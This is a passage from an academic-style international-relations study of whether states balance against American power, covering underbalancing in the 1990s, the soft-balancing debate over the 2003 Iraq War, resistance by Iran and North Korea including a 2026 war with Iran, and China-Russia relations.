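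Britain had a more stable government, but it put economic and social stability ahead of rearmament. It strengthened its air defences and kept its commitment to the Continent small. Schweller treats this as underbalancing. Other scholars think British leaders knew by 1936 that Germany was ahead, expected rearmament to close the gap in a few years, and were buying time. If so, Britain miscalculated, but domestic weakness was not the main cause.

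France before the First World War is a useful comparison because it faced the same neighbour, Germany. E-International Relations reports that disputes among republicans, royalists and the Church prevented an effective response to Germany between 1877 and 1898. Republicans feared that a stronger army would help their opponents regain power. After 1898 those disputes mattered less, the economy grew, and France balanced more effectively. The theory does not easily explain why France completed its alliance with Russia in 1894, while it was still badly divided. Domestic division may hinder internal balancing, which needs taxes and conscripts, more than it hinders making a treaty.

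### Was there a threat to underbalance against?

German and French restraint toward the United States in the 1990s was not underbalancing by Schweller's definition, which requires a dangerous aggressor that concessions cannot satisfy. The United States was not such an aggressor for any large European state, and Schweller apparently agreed. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, he wrote that other states do not balance against a unipole because they are too weak and, more importantly, because they see their own well-being as "inextricably tied up with" that of the leading state.

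Russia is a harder case. Its leaders did object to American policy, especially NATO's enlargement, and all four domestic problems were severe. President Boris Yeltsin ordered tanks to fire on the parliament building in October 1993. Russia then fought a war against separatists in Chechnya, often paid its soldiers months late, and defaulted on its debt in 1998. Foreign minister Andrei Kozyrev favoured close cooperation with the West, but in January 1996 Yeltsin replaced him with Yevgeny Primakov, who wanted to counter American dominance.

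These conditions explain Russia's weak response, but not every weak response is underbalancing. The United States had not attacked Russia, and the two governments were still bargaining. Russia signed an agreement with NATO in 1997, joined the G8 group of leading economies and received large international loans. It also had thousands of nuclear warheads to deter an invasion. Russian leaders had reason to resist American influence near their borders, but they did not face the kind of aggressor Schweller had in mind.

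China was a coherent state and did the most to balance, as the theory predicts. The Communist Party had used the army against protesters in 1989 and worried about its own survival, but it controlled taxation, the armed forces and public debate, and its leaders broadly agreed on a cautious strategy. However, China also had more reason to feel threatened than Germany or Japan, so its behaviour fits Walt's theory equally well.

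### Separating inability from lack of fear

A small defence budget looks the same whether a government is too weak to raise it or sees no reason to. Other evidence can help tell the two apart.

| Evidence | Afraid but unable | Able but unafraid |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on other priorities | The state struggles to pay for any of them | The state pays for large projects outside defence |
| Response to a different threat | Also weak | Fast, once the threat is clear |
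| Effect of a stronger economy and government | More forces suited to fighting the leading state | Little change in such forces |
| Private discussion among leaders | Alarm, and regret at their own weakness | Little discussion of the leading state as a danger |

Germany could raise money in the 1990s. It transferred around 4 per cent of its output a year to the former East Germany, more than twice what it spent on defence, and introduced a new income-tax surcharge to help pay for it. Reunification left less for other purposes, and Germany let its army shrink, but a government that feared the United States would have protected the army from cuts.

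Unstable governments could still react to a danger they recognised, and they turned to Washington for help because they did not regard the United States as the danger. Japan's government looked vulnerable, with eight changes of prime minister between 1991 and 2001, but after North Korea fired a missile over Japan in 1998, the cabinet decided within months to build spy satellites. The following year, Japan started joint research on missile defence with the United States.

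European behaviour towards Russia supports both explanations. For years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Germany spent no more than about 1.5 per cent of its output on defence. That looks much more like underbalancing than anything it did towards the United States. Yet three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germany's three-party coalition, less than three months old, announced a special fund of 100 billion euros for the armed forces. The domestic obstacles were real, but a sufficiently obvious threat overcame them. They might have slowed a European response to a hostile United States in the 1990s but probably would not have prevented one.

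Russia's record suggests that it held back mainly because it lacked the means. As its economy and central government recovered after 2000, military spending roughly doubled in a decade, and the government paid for new long-range missiles and submarines meant mainly to deter the United States. Its tone also hardened, notably in Vladimir Putin's 2007 Munich speech against a world with "one master". Some of this reflected new grievances, such as the Iraq War and American plans for missile defences in Europe, and much of the army prepared for wars in Chechnya and neighbouring countries. Still, unlike Germany, which could have afforded to act all along but did not want to, Russia had been complaining about American power before it could afford to do much about it.

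The best evidence would be private records, where leaders have less reason to perform for the public. Germany normally opens government files after thirty years and Britain after twenty, so historians can now compare what ministers said in the 1990s with what they spent. Schweller's explanation would be much stronger for Europe if those files showed that ministers feared the United States and complained that their parliaments would not pay for a response.

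## Was opposition to the Iraq War a form of balancing?

A government that cannot raise taxes or conscript soldiers can still vote against the United States at the United Nations. In early 2003 France, Germany and Russia worked together to try to stop the American invasion of Iraq. Some scholars saw this as a new kind of balancing, while others thought it was an ordinary disagreement over an unpopular war.

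### The idea of soft balancing

In September 2002 the Bush administration published a national security strategy that claimed a right to attack states before they posed an immediate danger. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, argued that this was changing how other major powers saw the United States. He thought they were already using soft balancing to delay, frustrate and undermine American policies, and he described four instruments:

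- denial of territory, or refusing American forces the bases, ports and airspace they need to reach a war
- entangling diplomacy, or using the procedures of international organisations to delay a war or make it look illegitimate
- economic strengthening, for example through trading blocs that leave the United States out
- signals of resolve, or cooperating repeatedly so that governments learn whether they can rely on one another.

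Pape warned that soft balancing could grow into hard balancing if the United States kept up its aggressive unilateral policies. Once several governments have opposed the United States together, each has more reason to trust the others, which raises p (the chance that joining will tip the outcome) in the earlier inequality, p × B > C + S. Voting against the United States also carries little risk, because it rarely punishes such votes severely.

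Paul expected soft balancing when the leading state's behaviour worries other major powers without threatening their sovereignty, when they depend on it for trade or security, and when it cannot easily retaliate. He emphasised legitimacy most. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto UN Security Council resolutions. A veto cannot stop an American invasion, but it can make other countries less willing to send peacekeepers afterwards.

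Paul's earlier example is the Kosovo war of 1999. Russia and China denied NATO Security Council approval to bomb Yugoslavia, but their own resolution to halt the bombing lost twelve votes to three. Russia suspended its cooperation with NATO, then helped persuade the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, to accept terms. Nearly 3,600 Russian troops joined the peacekeeping force. Paul concludes that Russia and China could not prevent the war but had some influence on the settlement.

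### The dispute over Iraq

On 12 September 2002 President Bush asked the UN to act against Iraq for failing to disarm. France and Russia objected to an American draft resolution that they thought would implicitly authorise force. In November the Security Council unanimously adopted a compromise, Resolution 1441, which sent weapons inspectors back to Iraq and warned of "serious consequences" if Iraq did not cooperate. The United States agreed to return to the Council for discussion before attacking, but maintained that it already had the authority to use force.

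In January 2003 the United States asked NATO to send surveillance aircraft and anti-missile batteries to Turkey, which borders Iraq. France, Germany and Belgium delayed the request for about a month, arguing that approving it would treat war as inevitable while UN weapons inspectors were still at work. NATO then approved the help through a committee that did not include France.

On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution, which declared that Iraq had missed its final opportunity to comply. France and Germany wanted to give the inspectors at least four more months. On 5 March France, Germany and Russia announced that they would not allow a resolution authorising force to pass, and China took the same position the next day. The sponsors could not find a majority in the Council and withdrew their draft. The invasion began on 20 March.

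Turkey's parliament had meanwhile voted on whether to let up to 62,000 American troops use the country to attack northern Iraq. On 1 March, 264 members voted in favour, 250 voted against and 19 abstained. The motion needed a majority of those present, or 267 votes, so it failed by three.

| | What it did | What this cost the United States |
|---|---|---|
| France | Threatened a veto, lobbied other Council members and delayed NATO's help for Turkey | UN authority for the invasion, and a month at NATO |
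| Germany | Refused to take part even with UN approval | German troops, but not the use of American bases in Germany |
| Russia | Joined France in threatening a veto | Little more than the French veto had already cost |
| China | Asked for more inspections and joined the other three late | Almost nothing extra |
| Turkey | Refused passage to American ground troops | A northern front; one division sailed round to Kuwait and arrived after Baghdad fell |

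Germany had the best opportunity to deny the United States the use of its territory, but it did not do so. American aircraft flew to the Gulf from German airfields, and German soldiers guarded American bases so that American troops could leave for the war. Turkey's refusal to let American ground troops invade from its territory was the most serious military obstacle, but it did not stop American forces from taking Baghdad within three weeks. Turkey opened its airspace to American aircraft on the day the invasion began.

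Opposition to the war hurt the United States more after the invasion. Paul points out that many governments would not send peacekeepers without UN approval. In July 2003, for example, India turned down an American request for about 17,000 troops. Other countries paid more than four-fifths of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorised, but the United States paid for most of the Iraq War itself. UN approval would probably have brought in more money and troops, though some governments would have stayed away from such a dangerous occupation anyway.

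The opposition did not last long. Two days after the invasion began, French President Jacques Chirac promised to block any resolution that let the United States and Britain administer Iraq. On 22 May France, Germany, Russia and China voted for a resolution that recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers. In June 2004 Resolution 1546 provided for an interim Iraqi government and an end to the formal occupation, which Paul sees as a partial victory for the opponents. But by then the growing insurgency had given Washington its own reasons to hand over power.

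### Four other explanations

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005), in *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, objected that supporters of the soft-balancing argument had not considered other reasons for opposing the United States. A government may want money for itself or a powerful industry. It may be dealing with a problem in its own region, such as terrorism or refugees, that is unrelated to American power. It may believe that an American policy is a mistake and want more bargaining power in the next dispute. Or its leaders may expect to win votes by opposing the United States.

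Brooks and Wohlforth counted a policy as soft balancing only if it promised to put real constraints on the United States or shift power away from it, and if the government gave something up for it, as their earlier test required. They gave little weight to speeches about a multipolar world, because any of the four other motives can produce them. For instance, a leader who wants votes will not admit that if he can claim to be defending the balance of power.

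They also counted an action as soft balancing only if states would not take it against a weaker United States, and only if it protected them from a threat that came directly from the United States. France's fear that an invasion would create more terrorists did not meet the second condition, because the direct threat would come from the terrorists.

### Their verdict on Iraq

Brooks and Wohlforth traced Germany's position to its September 2002 election. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder was behind in the polls, and his advisers told him he needed to win back left-wing voters who opposed war. On 26 August Vice President Dick Cheney called for a preventive war and questioned the value of going through the UN. Schröder relaunched his campaign around opposition to the war and narrowly won. He had expressed doubts about an invasion before the campaign, but he never presented his policy as a way to balance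 American power.

Turkey's government wanted to help the United States. The ruling party's leaders had negotiated over economic aid, the future of Iraq's Kurds and where Turkish troops could go, and they put a motion to parliament to approve the result. Many Turks remembered the economic damage of the 1991 war and feared that an independent Kurdish state in Iraq would encourage Kurds in Turkey to seek independence too. The army and the opposition expected the motion to pass and left the ruling party to take the blame. Some members of parliament apparently did not know that abstentions would count against it. After the motion failed, senior generals tried to get the decision reversed.

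Russia had money at stake. The Russian company Lukoil held a contract in Iraq worth about $12 billion, and Iraq owed Russia about $8 billion. President Vladimir Putin did not commit himself until France and Germany agreed to lead the opposition, which reduced the risk for Russia. He continued to cooperate with Washington on intelligence, arms control and Afghanistan. Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, reportedly summed up the American response as "punish France, ignore Germany, and forgive Russia".

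France is the most difficult case, because Chirac spoke of a multipolar world and worked hard to defeat the second resolution. Brooks and Wohlforth argued that he opposed the war mainly because he thought it was unwise. French officials expected a long and bloody occupation that would increase terrorism, and France has a large Muslim population. Siding with Schröder also helped Chirac regain the initiative in the European Union, and opposing Washington was popular at home. France also wanted major decisions about war to go through the Security Council, where its veto gives it more influence than its army does.

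Until January 2003, France was preparing to take part in the war. It readied an aircraft carrier and discussed sending about 15,000 troops. President Chirac would have had little reason to consider helping the United States take control of Iraq if he had been trying to check American power. After learning that Bush would invade regardless of what the inspectors found, French officials offered a compromise. If Washington did not ask for a second UN resolution, France would state its disapproval and otherwise stand aside. Bush refused because the British prime minister, Tony Blair, needed a vote on the resolution for domestic reasons.

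Brooks and Wohlforth rightly take this offer as evidence that France did not want a confrontation. It is weaker evidence that France had given up on constraining the United States, because the invasion would still have lacked explicit UN approval. The military preparations are harder to reconcile with soft balancing.

France's behaviour in 1999 also supports the view that it objected to the Iraq War in particular. That year, it joined the bombing of Yugoslavia without the Security Council's approval. When France agreed with an American war, it was willing to bypass the Council it defended in 2003.

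### What would count as a threat?

Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that soft balancing played no discernible role in the Iraq dispute. They conceded that if the term included bargaining over policy, soft balancing would have been a contributing cause, though not the main one.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Brooks and Wohlforth look for fear of a direct threat from the United States, whereas Paul expects soft balancing when the threat is limited. The evidence that France felt safe from the United States therefore counts against soft balancing under Brooks and Wohlforth's definition, but not under Paul's.

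A better test is whether these governments would have opposed the same invasion by a weaker United States. Schröder would still have needed left-wing votes, the Turks would still have worried about the Kurds, Putin would still have had Iraqi contracts to protect, and Chirac would still have expected more terrorism. But France's interest in the Security Council depends partly on American power, since France values its veto as a way to influence a country it cannot stop by force. Soft balancing was probably a minor motive for France, and there is little sign of it in Germany or Turkey.

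The United States punished France, Germany and Russia for opposing the war, but only mildly by the standards of great-power rivalry. In December 2003 the Pentagon barred their companies from bidding for main reconstruction contracts worth $18.6 billion. All three countries remained on working terms with Washington.

### Russia's partners and Europe's army

Brooks and Wohlforth applied the same test to three other cases. The strongest candidate for balancing was Russia's partnerships with China and India, because Russian arms sales did shift some military power away from the United States. But Russia's friendship treaty with China was not an alliance, and the regional organisation the two countries had founded with Central Asian states dealt mostly with separatists and terrorists. Russia's arms industry also needed customers, since only 10 per cent of its firms received orders from the Russian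 state in 2001. Brooks and Wohlforth thought Moscow would have been just as keen to sell if the United States had cut its military budget by two-thirds.

This argument is convincing about Russia, the seller, but less so about China, the buyer. They argued that China had wanted a stronger position over Taiwan since 1949, so its purchases could not be a reaction to American dominance after 1991. But the ships China bought from Russia after the 1996 Taiwan crisis were part of its build-up against the American navy, so China was balancing even if Russia was only earning money.

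Russia was also helping Iran build a nuclear reactor at Bushehr, over American objections. The contract was worth up to $1 billion, and Russia's atomic energy ministry depended on foreign sales for about half of its work. When evidence of a wider Iranian nuclear programme emerged in 2002 and 2003, Russia pressed Iran to accept stricter inspections and return its used fuel. Russia would have had less reason to do this if it had wanted Iran as a counterweight to the United States.

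The last case was the European Union's defence policy. Brooks and Wohlforth found that European governments wanted forces for crises like those in the Balkans because they doubted that the United States would always deal with such crises. Spending on peacekeepers also left less money for weapons that could compete with American ones.

### Was it only diplomatic friction?

Lieber and Alexander object that soft balancing looks the same as ordinary diplomatic friction, and Cold War history supports them. In the decade after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, France left NATO's military command and bought large amounts of American gold to undermine the dollar-based monetary system. The main European allies refused to help in Vietnam. These disputes were at least as serious as most of those in 2003, but they took place when the Soviet Union was still balancing the United States. Similar behaviour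 after 1991 is therefore weak evidence that states were reacting to American dominance.

Paul answered with a narrower definition in his 2018 book, *Restraining Great Powers*. Paul, He and Wivel (2025) repeat it in *Soft balancing in the regions* and admit that the first writers on soft balancing had defined it too loosely. Under this definition, states use institutions, informal coalitions and economic sanctions to try to restrain a power or its aggressive policies, making its actions look less legitimate and its goals harder to reach. They must do this deliberately and consistently over time. Paul, He and Wivel also object that critics expect soft balancing to succeed, although hard balancing often fails too.

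Requiring consistency is an improvement because it keeps a single hostile vote from counting as balancing. The coalition against the Iraq War meets this requirement only weakly. France, Germany and Russia campaigned together from about January to April 2003, and by late May all three were voting with the United States.

The book applies the concept far beyond the United States, from European diplomacy after 1815 to the League of Nations' failed attempts to restrain Japan, Italy and Germany in the 1930s. In Jervis, Chan and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable 10-29*, the reviewers praised the book, but all had some concern that it stretched the term too far. Steve Chan asked what would count as a failure to soft balance. For example, if a Chinese veto on Syria is soft balancing, it is unclear how to describe a Chinese abstention that lets an American resolution pass. He also wanted Paul to look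 for cases where the theory predicts soft balancing but none occurs.

Chan's second request is more important. Pape and Paul started from cases in which states had resisted the United States, so they could not show how often states accepted similar American behaviour. Chan also asked whether American sanctions on Russia or tariffs on China count as soft balancing. If they do, any state can use soft balancing against any other, and its use is little evidence of how states respond to the strongest one.

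### Latin America, 1898–1936

In *Soft balancing in the Americas*, Friedman and Long (2015) test the idea on an older case for which governments' private papers are available. After the Spanish-American War of 1898, the United States repeatedly sent troops into Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean. No country in the region could match it, so Friedman and Long treat the Western Hemisphere as a unipolar system of its own. They argue that Argentina and Mexico led other governments in using international law, conferences and public rhetoric to establish a rule against military intervention.

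In 1902, after European warships blockaded Venezuela over unpaid debts, the Argentine foreign minister Luis María Drago argued that no state should use force to collect debts from another. Latin American governments pressed for a general ban on intervention at a conference in Havana in 1928, but the United States resisted. It accepted the ban with reservations in 1933 and more fully in 1936. American marines left Nicaragua in 1933 and Haiti in 1934.

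Friedman and Long argue that this campaign contributed to a change in American policy that lasted into the 1950s. The Depression, which made occupations harder to afford, and years of guerrilla war against the marines in Nicaragua also contributed. Still, this case is less open than most to Chan's worry about stretching, because weaker states pursued the same aim against the same power for more than three decades. Such persistence is hard to explain with Brooks and Wohlforth's alternatives, though each government also had its own disputes with Washington.

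The Latin American campaign did not turn into a military alliance against the United States, and Friedman and Long conclude that soft balancing need not lead to hard balancing. It may even make hard balancing less likely, if the stronger state changes the behaviour that others object to.

### Did hard balancing follow?

Pape's warning depended on the United States pursuing further aggressive policies, and it did not invade another country on the same grounds in the rest of that decade, so his prediction was never fully tested. But if preventive war alarmed other states as much as he thought, the governments that most strongly opposed the invasion of Iraq should have done at least some hard balancing.

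According to Brooks and Wohlforth, France and Germany were hurrying to repair relations with Washington by 2005, and had begun before Bush made any conciliatory gesture. Germany's shrinking defence effort and France's return to NATO's military command are also evidence against hard balancing.

Cooperation between France, Germany and Russia in 2003 also did not create the lasting trust on which Pape's mechanism depends. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, France and Germany joined the United States in imposing sanctions on it. Russia did rearm, but probably more because of its economic recovery and its dispute with NATO than because of Iraq. China began its naval build-up before Bush took office, and its partnership with Russia became much closer mainly after Russia broke with the West over Ukraine.

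Iraqi insurgents did more than the Security Council to discourage another such invasion. By the end of 2011 nearly 4,500 American troops had died in Iraq, most of them after Bush declared in May 2003 that major combat was over.

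## How did weak and hostile states resist American power?

Iraqi insurgents killed thousands of American soldiers without an air force or a navy. The governments of Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Iran also tried to resist the United States without matching its forces. They turned to some mix of nuclear programmes, armed groups abroad, terrorism and threats to shipping, with very different results.

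### Why they had to fend for themselves

During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could often get help from the other. Monteiro argued in *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011–12) that this option disappeared with the Soviet Union. He expected Russia and China, already safe behind their own nuclear weapons, to stay on good terms with Washington. They also lacked the means to defend a distant country against American forces. After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained that "we don't have a patron anymore."

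Most small states in this position give way. Monteiro expected resistance mainly from those whose local rivals were American allies, because American support for a rival makes the existing situation harder to accept. A state that resists has to arm itself, and it should want a nuclear weapon above all. The United States has a strong reason to prevent this, since a nuclear-armed government is very hard to coerce or overthrow. If the weaker state gives up its nuclear programme, it remains vulnerable, but if it refuses, the United States may attack before the weapon is ready.

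War can also start because a small state misjudges what the United States will tolerate, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Either kind of war gives other hostile governments more reason to arm, and more time to do it while American forces are busy. Cuba and Venezuela were hostile too but did not try to build nuclear weapons. Monteiro thought they were too near the United States to start a programme without provoking an attack.

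### Was the unipolar world more violent?

Monteiro counted four American wars between 1990 and 2011, in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The United States was at war in 13 of those 22 years. The period made up less than 10 per cent of American history but more than 25 per cent of the country's time at war. By his count, great powers spent 59 per cent of the years after 1989 at war, compared with 16 per cent during the Cold War and 18 per cent between 1816 and 1945.

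Wohlforth (2012) praised Monteiro's theory but rejected his claim that unipolarity was not peaceful. He argued that the world after 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern state system began, whether measured by the number of wars, the number of people killed or the chance that a given state was at war. He called Monteiro's statistic "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He also pointed out that over 90 per cent of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in those two countries, which a theory about relations between states does not easily explain.

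The figures support much of this criticism. Eleven of the 13 war years are 2001 to 2011, when the United States was fighting in Afghanistan, Iraq or both. Monteiro's Cold War figure also averages the United States with the Soviet Union. In Korea and Vietnam alone, the United States fought for about 13 of the 44 Cold War years, or 30 per cent, so the American share roughly doubled after 1989 rather than nearly quadrupling.

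But one state can fight more often even when there are fewer wars overall, and Monteiro's figures show that American superiority did not make every weak state submit. Wohlforth's more damaging objection is that small states have trouble finding reliable protectors in any international system. If he is right, the absence of a second superpower matters less than Monteiro thought.

### Cheaper than matching American forces

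Each method of resistance avoids a direct contest with the American armed forces, but each also has a serious drawback.

| Method | Why it is cheaper | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear programme | A few warheads can threaten terrible losses, however strong the enemy's other forces are | The enemy may attack before the weapons are ready |
| Proxy forces | Local fighters supply the manpower and take most of the casualties | They have their own aims, and the enemy may retaliate against their sponsor |
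| Terrorism | Small groups can attack civilians whom no army can fully protect | It unites the victims and invites retaliation |
| Disruption of trade routes | Shipowners and insurers stop using a route once it looks unsafe | It hurts neighbours and often the attacker's own trade |

The September 2001 attacks show that terrorism is cheap but can bring severe retaliation on its supporters. The official American inquiry found that al-Qaeda spent at most $500,000 on the attacks, which killed nearly 3,000 people. Within three months, the United States and its Afghan allies had overthrown the Taliban government that sheltered al-Qaeda. The Taliban regained power in 2021, but only after twenty years of war.

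Iran relied more on proxies and missiles. The anthropologist Narges Bajoghli, cited by the German broadcaster DW, traces this strategy to the American arms embargo that followed Iran's 1979 revolution. Hatzidiakos (2026), in *The strategy Iran built for forty years*, adds that the rapid defeat of Iraq's army in 2003 pushed Iran further towards making any victory over it too expensive. Iran armed Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen, and built large numbers of cheap drones. The Greek research institute ELIAMEP puts the price of one such drone at $20,000 and of a Patriot interceptor missile at $3 million.

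### Iraq, Libya and North Korea

| | Nuclear programme | What the United States did | What happened to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Ended after 1991 | Invaded in 2003 | Fell within three weeks |
| Libya | Given up from December 2003 | Joined an air campaign in 2011 | Rebels overthrew it and killed its leader |
| North Korea | First test in 2006 | Imposed sanctions and negotiated | Survived |
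| Iran | Enriched uranium but built no known weapon | Bombed it in 2025 and 2026 | Lost its supreme leader but survived |

Iraq gave up its nuclear programme reluctantly, after UN sanctions cut off the materials it needed. Monteiro reports that Saddam Hussein refused to back down in 2003 because he expected France or Russia to prevent an invasion, or American casualties to stop one, but neither happened. The Bush administration believed that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons, so Iraq risked being attacked over a programme it had given up, with no bomb to deter the attack.

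Libya had supported terrorist groups for years, and in 1988 a Libyan bomb destroyed an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The UN imposed sanctions. In December 2003 Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and by 2006 the United States had restored full diplomatic relations. In 2011, when he tried to crush an uprising, NATO aircraft bombed his forces.

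Other governments soon cited Libya as a warning. In March 2011 North Korea's foreign ministry described Libya's disarmament as a trick to make the country easier to attack. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, contrasted Gaddafi's decision with Iran's refusal to give way. Both countries were already committed to nuclear programmes, so Libya's example may have reinforced their policies more than it changed them. Gaddafi was also far from having a usable weapon in 2003, and disarming brought him several years of better relations with the West. A bomb might have kept NATO out of the war, but it would not have prevented the uprising.

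North Korea is the clearest case of successful nuclear resistance. Monteiro notes that two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that they already had nuclear weapons. In 2017 North Korea tested missiles that could reach the continental United States. But it had other protection before it had a bomb. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing its main nuclear site and held back, partly because North Korean artillery could devastate Seoul. North Korea also had a defence treaty with China, which supplied much of its food and fuel. Monteiro claims that hostile states had no great-power sponsor, but this is true of North Korea only because he did not count China as a great power. Few other governments have a rival's capital within artillery range or a neighbour like China, so North Korea's experience is a poor guide for them.

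### The war with Iran

Iran tried to stay close to a nuclear weapon without building one, hoping to deter an attack without giving its enemies a reason for one. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites anyway in June 2025. On 28 February 2026, while Washington and Tehran were still negotiating over the programme, the two allies attacked again and killed Khamenei. President Trump's stated aims included destroying Iran's navy and ending the threat from its proxies (Congressional Research Service 2026). He also urged Iranians to take over their government.

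Iran could not protect its leaders or its airspace, and The National (2026) reported that it lost much of its navy and air force in the first hours. But it could still retaliate. The British foreign secretary told Parliament on 17 March that Iran had fired over 900 missiles and 3,000 drones across 13 countries (Hansard, 2026). Air defences intercepted the vast majority. At ELIAMEP's prices, 3,000 drones would have cost Iran $60 million, while firing one Patriot missile at each would have cost $9 billion. The defenders spent less than that because they also used cheaper weapons against drones.

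Iran did far more damage by closing the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. The Modern War Institute at West Point reports that four crude oil tankers passed through on 1 March, down from a daily average of 24 in January. By 12 March tanker traffic had fallen by about 92 per cent. War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, argues that sinking Iran's fleet did not solve this problem, because Iran could threaten merchant ships with mines and other weapons that did not require a conventional navy. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that American planners had long expected Iran to try to close the strait.

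The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and in June signed a memorandum to end the war, but the ceasefire collapsed in July after Iran attacked merchant ships. In October Iran set seven conditions for reopening the strait (The National, *Iran says Strait of Hormuz will not reopen*, 2026). By late November, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), talks had stalled, the two countries were still exchanging strikes at a lower intensity, and the United States was blockading Iranian ports.

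Russia gave Iran the best-documented outside help. The Middle East Institute (2026), a Washington think tank, says that Russia supplied components for advanced drones and satellite data for attacks on American forces, but did not intervene directly. *Trump says he does not believe China and Russia help Iran* (Singh, Banco and Landay, 2026) reports that American intelligence found that China had also provided satellite images and weapons components, though Trump doubted this.

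Russia's help to Iran had narrow limits. A Carnegie Endowment analysis from April says the Kremlin was testing how much it could do without angering the United States, Israel and the Gulf states too much. It also cites a report that Moscow had offered to stop sharing intelligence with Iran if the United States stopped sharing it with Ukraine. China did not defend Iran either, though it was much stronger in 2026 than in 1991 and Lind already counts it as a second great power. This supports Wohlforth's doubt that hostile states lack protectors only because the world is unipolar.

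Most of the forces that fought on Iran's side were its own partners, including Hezbollah, the Houthis and Iraqi militias. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates had tried to stay on workable terms with Tehran, but they attacked Iran after its missiles struck their territory. Walt's theory predicts this, since Iran was the nearest and most immediate danger to them.

### Did resistance constrain the United States?

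The Pentagon estimated in November 2026 that the war had cost it $48.3 billion. That is about six times what Iran spent on its armed forces in 2024, but only about a twentieth of the annual American military budget. The Modern War Institute expects the United States to need at least three years to restore its stocks of several important weapons. Higher fuel prices contributed to the Republicans' heavy defeat in November's congressional elections.

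These costs did not prevent the attack, but they affected what Washington tried to achieve. It first encouraged Iranians to overthrow their government, then later concentrated on nuclear negotiations and on reopening a strait that had been open before the war. In July, Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) found that the Iranian government had survived and was still refusing to stop enriching uranium. Iran had also added control of the strait to its demands. It had constrained American power, but it had lost its leader and much of its fleet, and its economic crisis was worsening.

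This leverage may also weaken over time. RUSI's *Middle Powers and the Illusion of a Post-America Middle East* notes that Arab oil producers hurt much stronger countries with their 1973 embargo but could not sustain it, partly because their customers adapted. Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026) presents the strait as Iran's strongest source of leverage. Importers who agree have good reason to look for other routes and suppliers.

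The nuclear programmes and missile forces of Iran and North Korea count as internal balancing, since both governments armed partly to check the United States. They also had nearer enemies to arm against, above all Israel and South Korea. The programmes pass Brooks and Wohlforth's test, because both governments accepted decades of sanctions to pursue them. Al-Qaeda's attacks do not count as balancing, because the term covers only the actions of states. Iran and North Korea also did not balance in the way that Waltz predicted, because a small state can make itself dangerous to attack, but only a state with a large economy can narrow the American lead.

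## Has balancing against the United States now begun?

China has the large economy that Iran and North Korea lack, and it has narrowed the American lead more than any other state has. Some observers think a counter-coalition is forming around China and Russia, or inside BRICS. Others point to American allies, many of which were already rearming when the tariff and Greenland disputes of 2025 and 2026 led them to look for new partners. We can judge all three by whether a government is adding military capability or commitment against the United States, and making sacrifices to do so that it would not otherwise make.

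### China's build-up

In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and Wohlforth identified 13 kinds of equipment that allow a state to control the open sea, the air and space. China had less than 20 per cent of the American level in eight of them and more than a third in only two, military satellites and large surface warships. The United States had 68 nuclear submarines that China could not track, while China had 12 that were noisy enough for American sensors to follow in deep water. Brooks and Wohlforth concluded that China would need decades to compete worldwide.

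Worldwide totals understate China's strength near its coast, because the United States spreads its forces across several regions. If China has a third as many large warships as the United States, and the United States can keep only a third of its own in the western Pacific, the two countries would have about the same number there. Brooks and Wohlforth accept that China has made the waters near its shores a "fiercely contested zone".

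China clearly meets the capability half of the standard. The cost half is less certain, since Brooks and Wohlforth put its military spending at a steady 2 per cent of output, compared with a Soviet share in double digits throughout the Cold War. A constant share suggests no special effort, although China could have let its share fall, as Germany did for two decades after 1991. China also chose expensive weapons for use against a distant country's navy, and it now buys more military equipment each year than the United States. Even if the United States were weak, China would want to be able to take Taiwan, but it would need far fewer missiles that can reach American ships and bases.

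### What China and Russia have promised each other

China and Russia have not promised to fight for each other. Their *Treaty of Good-Neighborliness and Friendly Cooperation* (2001, text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) requires them to consult immediately if either feels threatened. Neither may join an alliance that endangers the other's security, and the treaty is not "directed against any third country". Both governments have made stronger promises to other countries.

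| Treaty | Duty after an attack on one party |
|---|---|
| NATO, 1949 | Treat it as an attack on all, though each member chooses its response |
| China and the Soviet Union, 1950 | Give military help at once if the attacker is Japan or an ally of Japan |
| China and North Korea, 1961 | Give military help at once |
| China and Russia, 2001 | Consult |
| Russia and North Korea, 2024 | Give military help without delay |

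China and Russia have repeatedly declined to accept a mutual-defence duty, which would at least force each government to consider fighting the other's war. Such a duty would not guarantee a lasting alliance. China and the Soviet Union signed a mutual-defence treaty in 1950, but they fell out within about ten years and fought on their border in 1969.

In May 2026 Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin extended the 2001 treaty for another five years, starting in February 2027. In a joint statement in October, their prime ministers again described the relationship as non-allied, non-confrontational and not aimed at any third country (Xinhua, *中俄总理第三十一次定期会晤联合公报（全文）*, 2026). The two governments declared a friendship with "no limits" shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but they have since dropped the phrase. Wishnick, in *Russia and China's Grand Strategy*, finds that both prefer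 the flexibility of a looser partnership. She cites a Chinese researcher who warns of a "hijacking effect", in which one partner drags the other into its conflict.

### What they give each other

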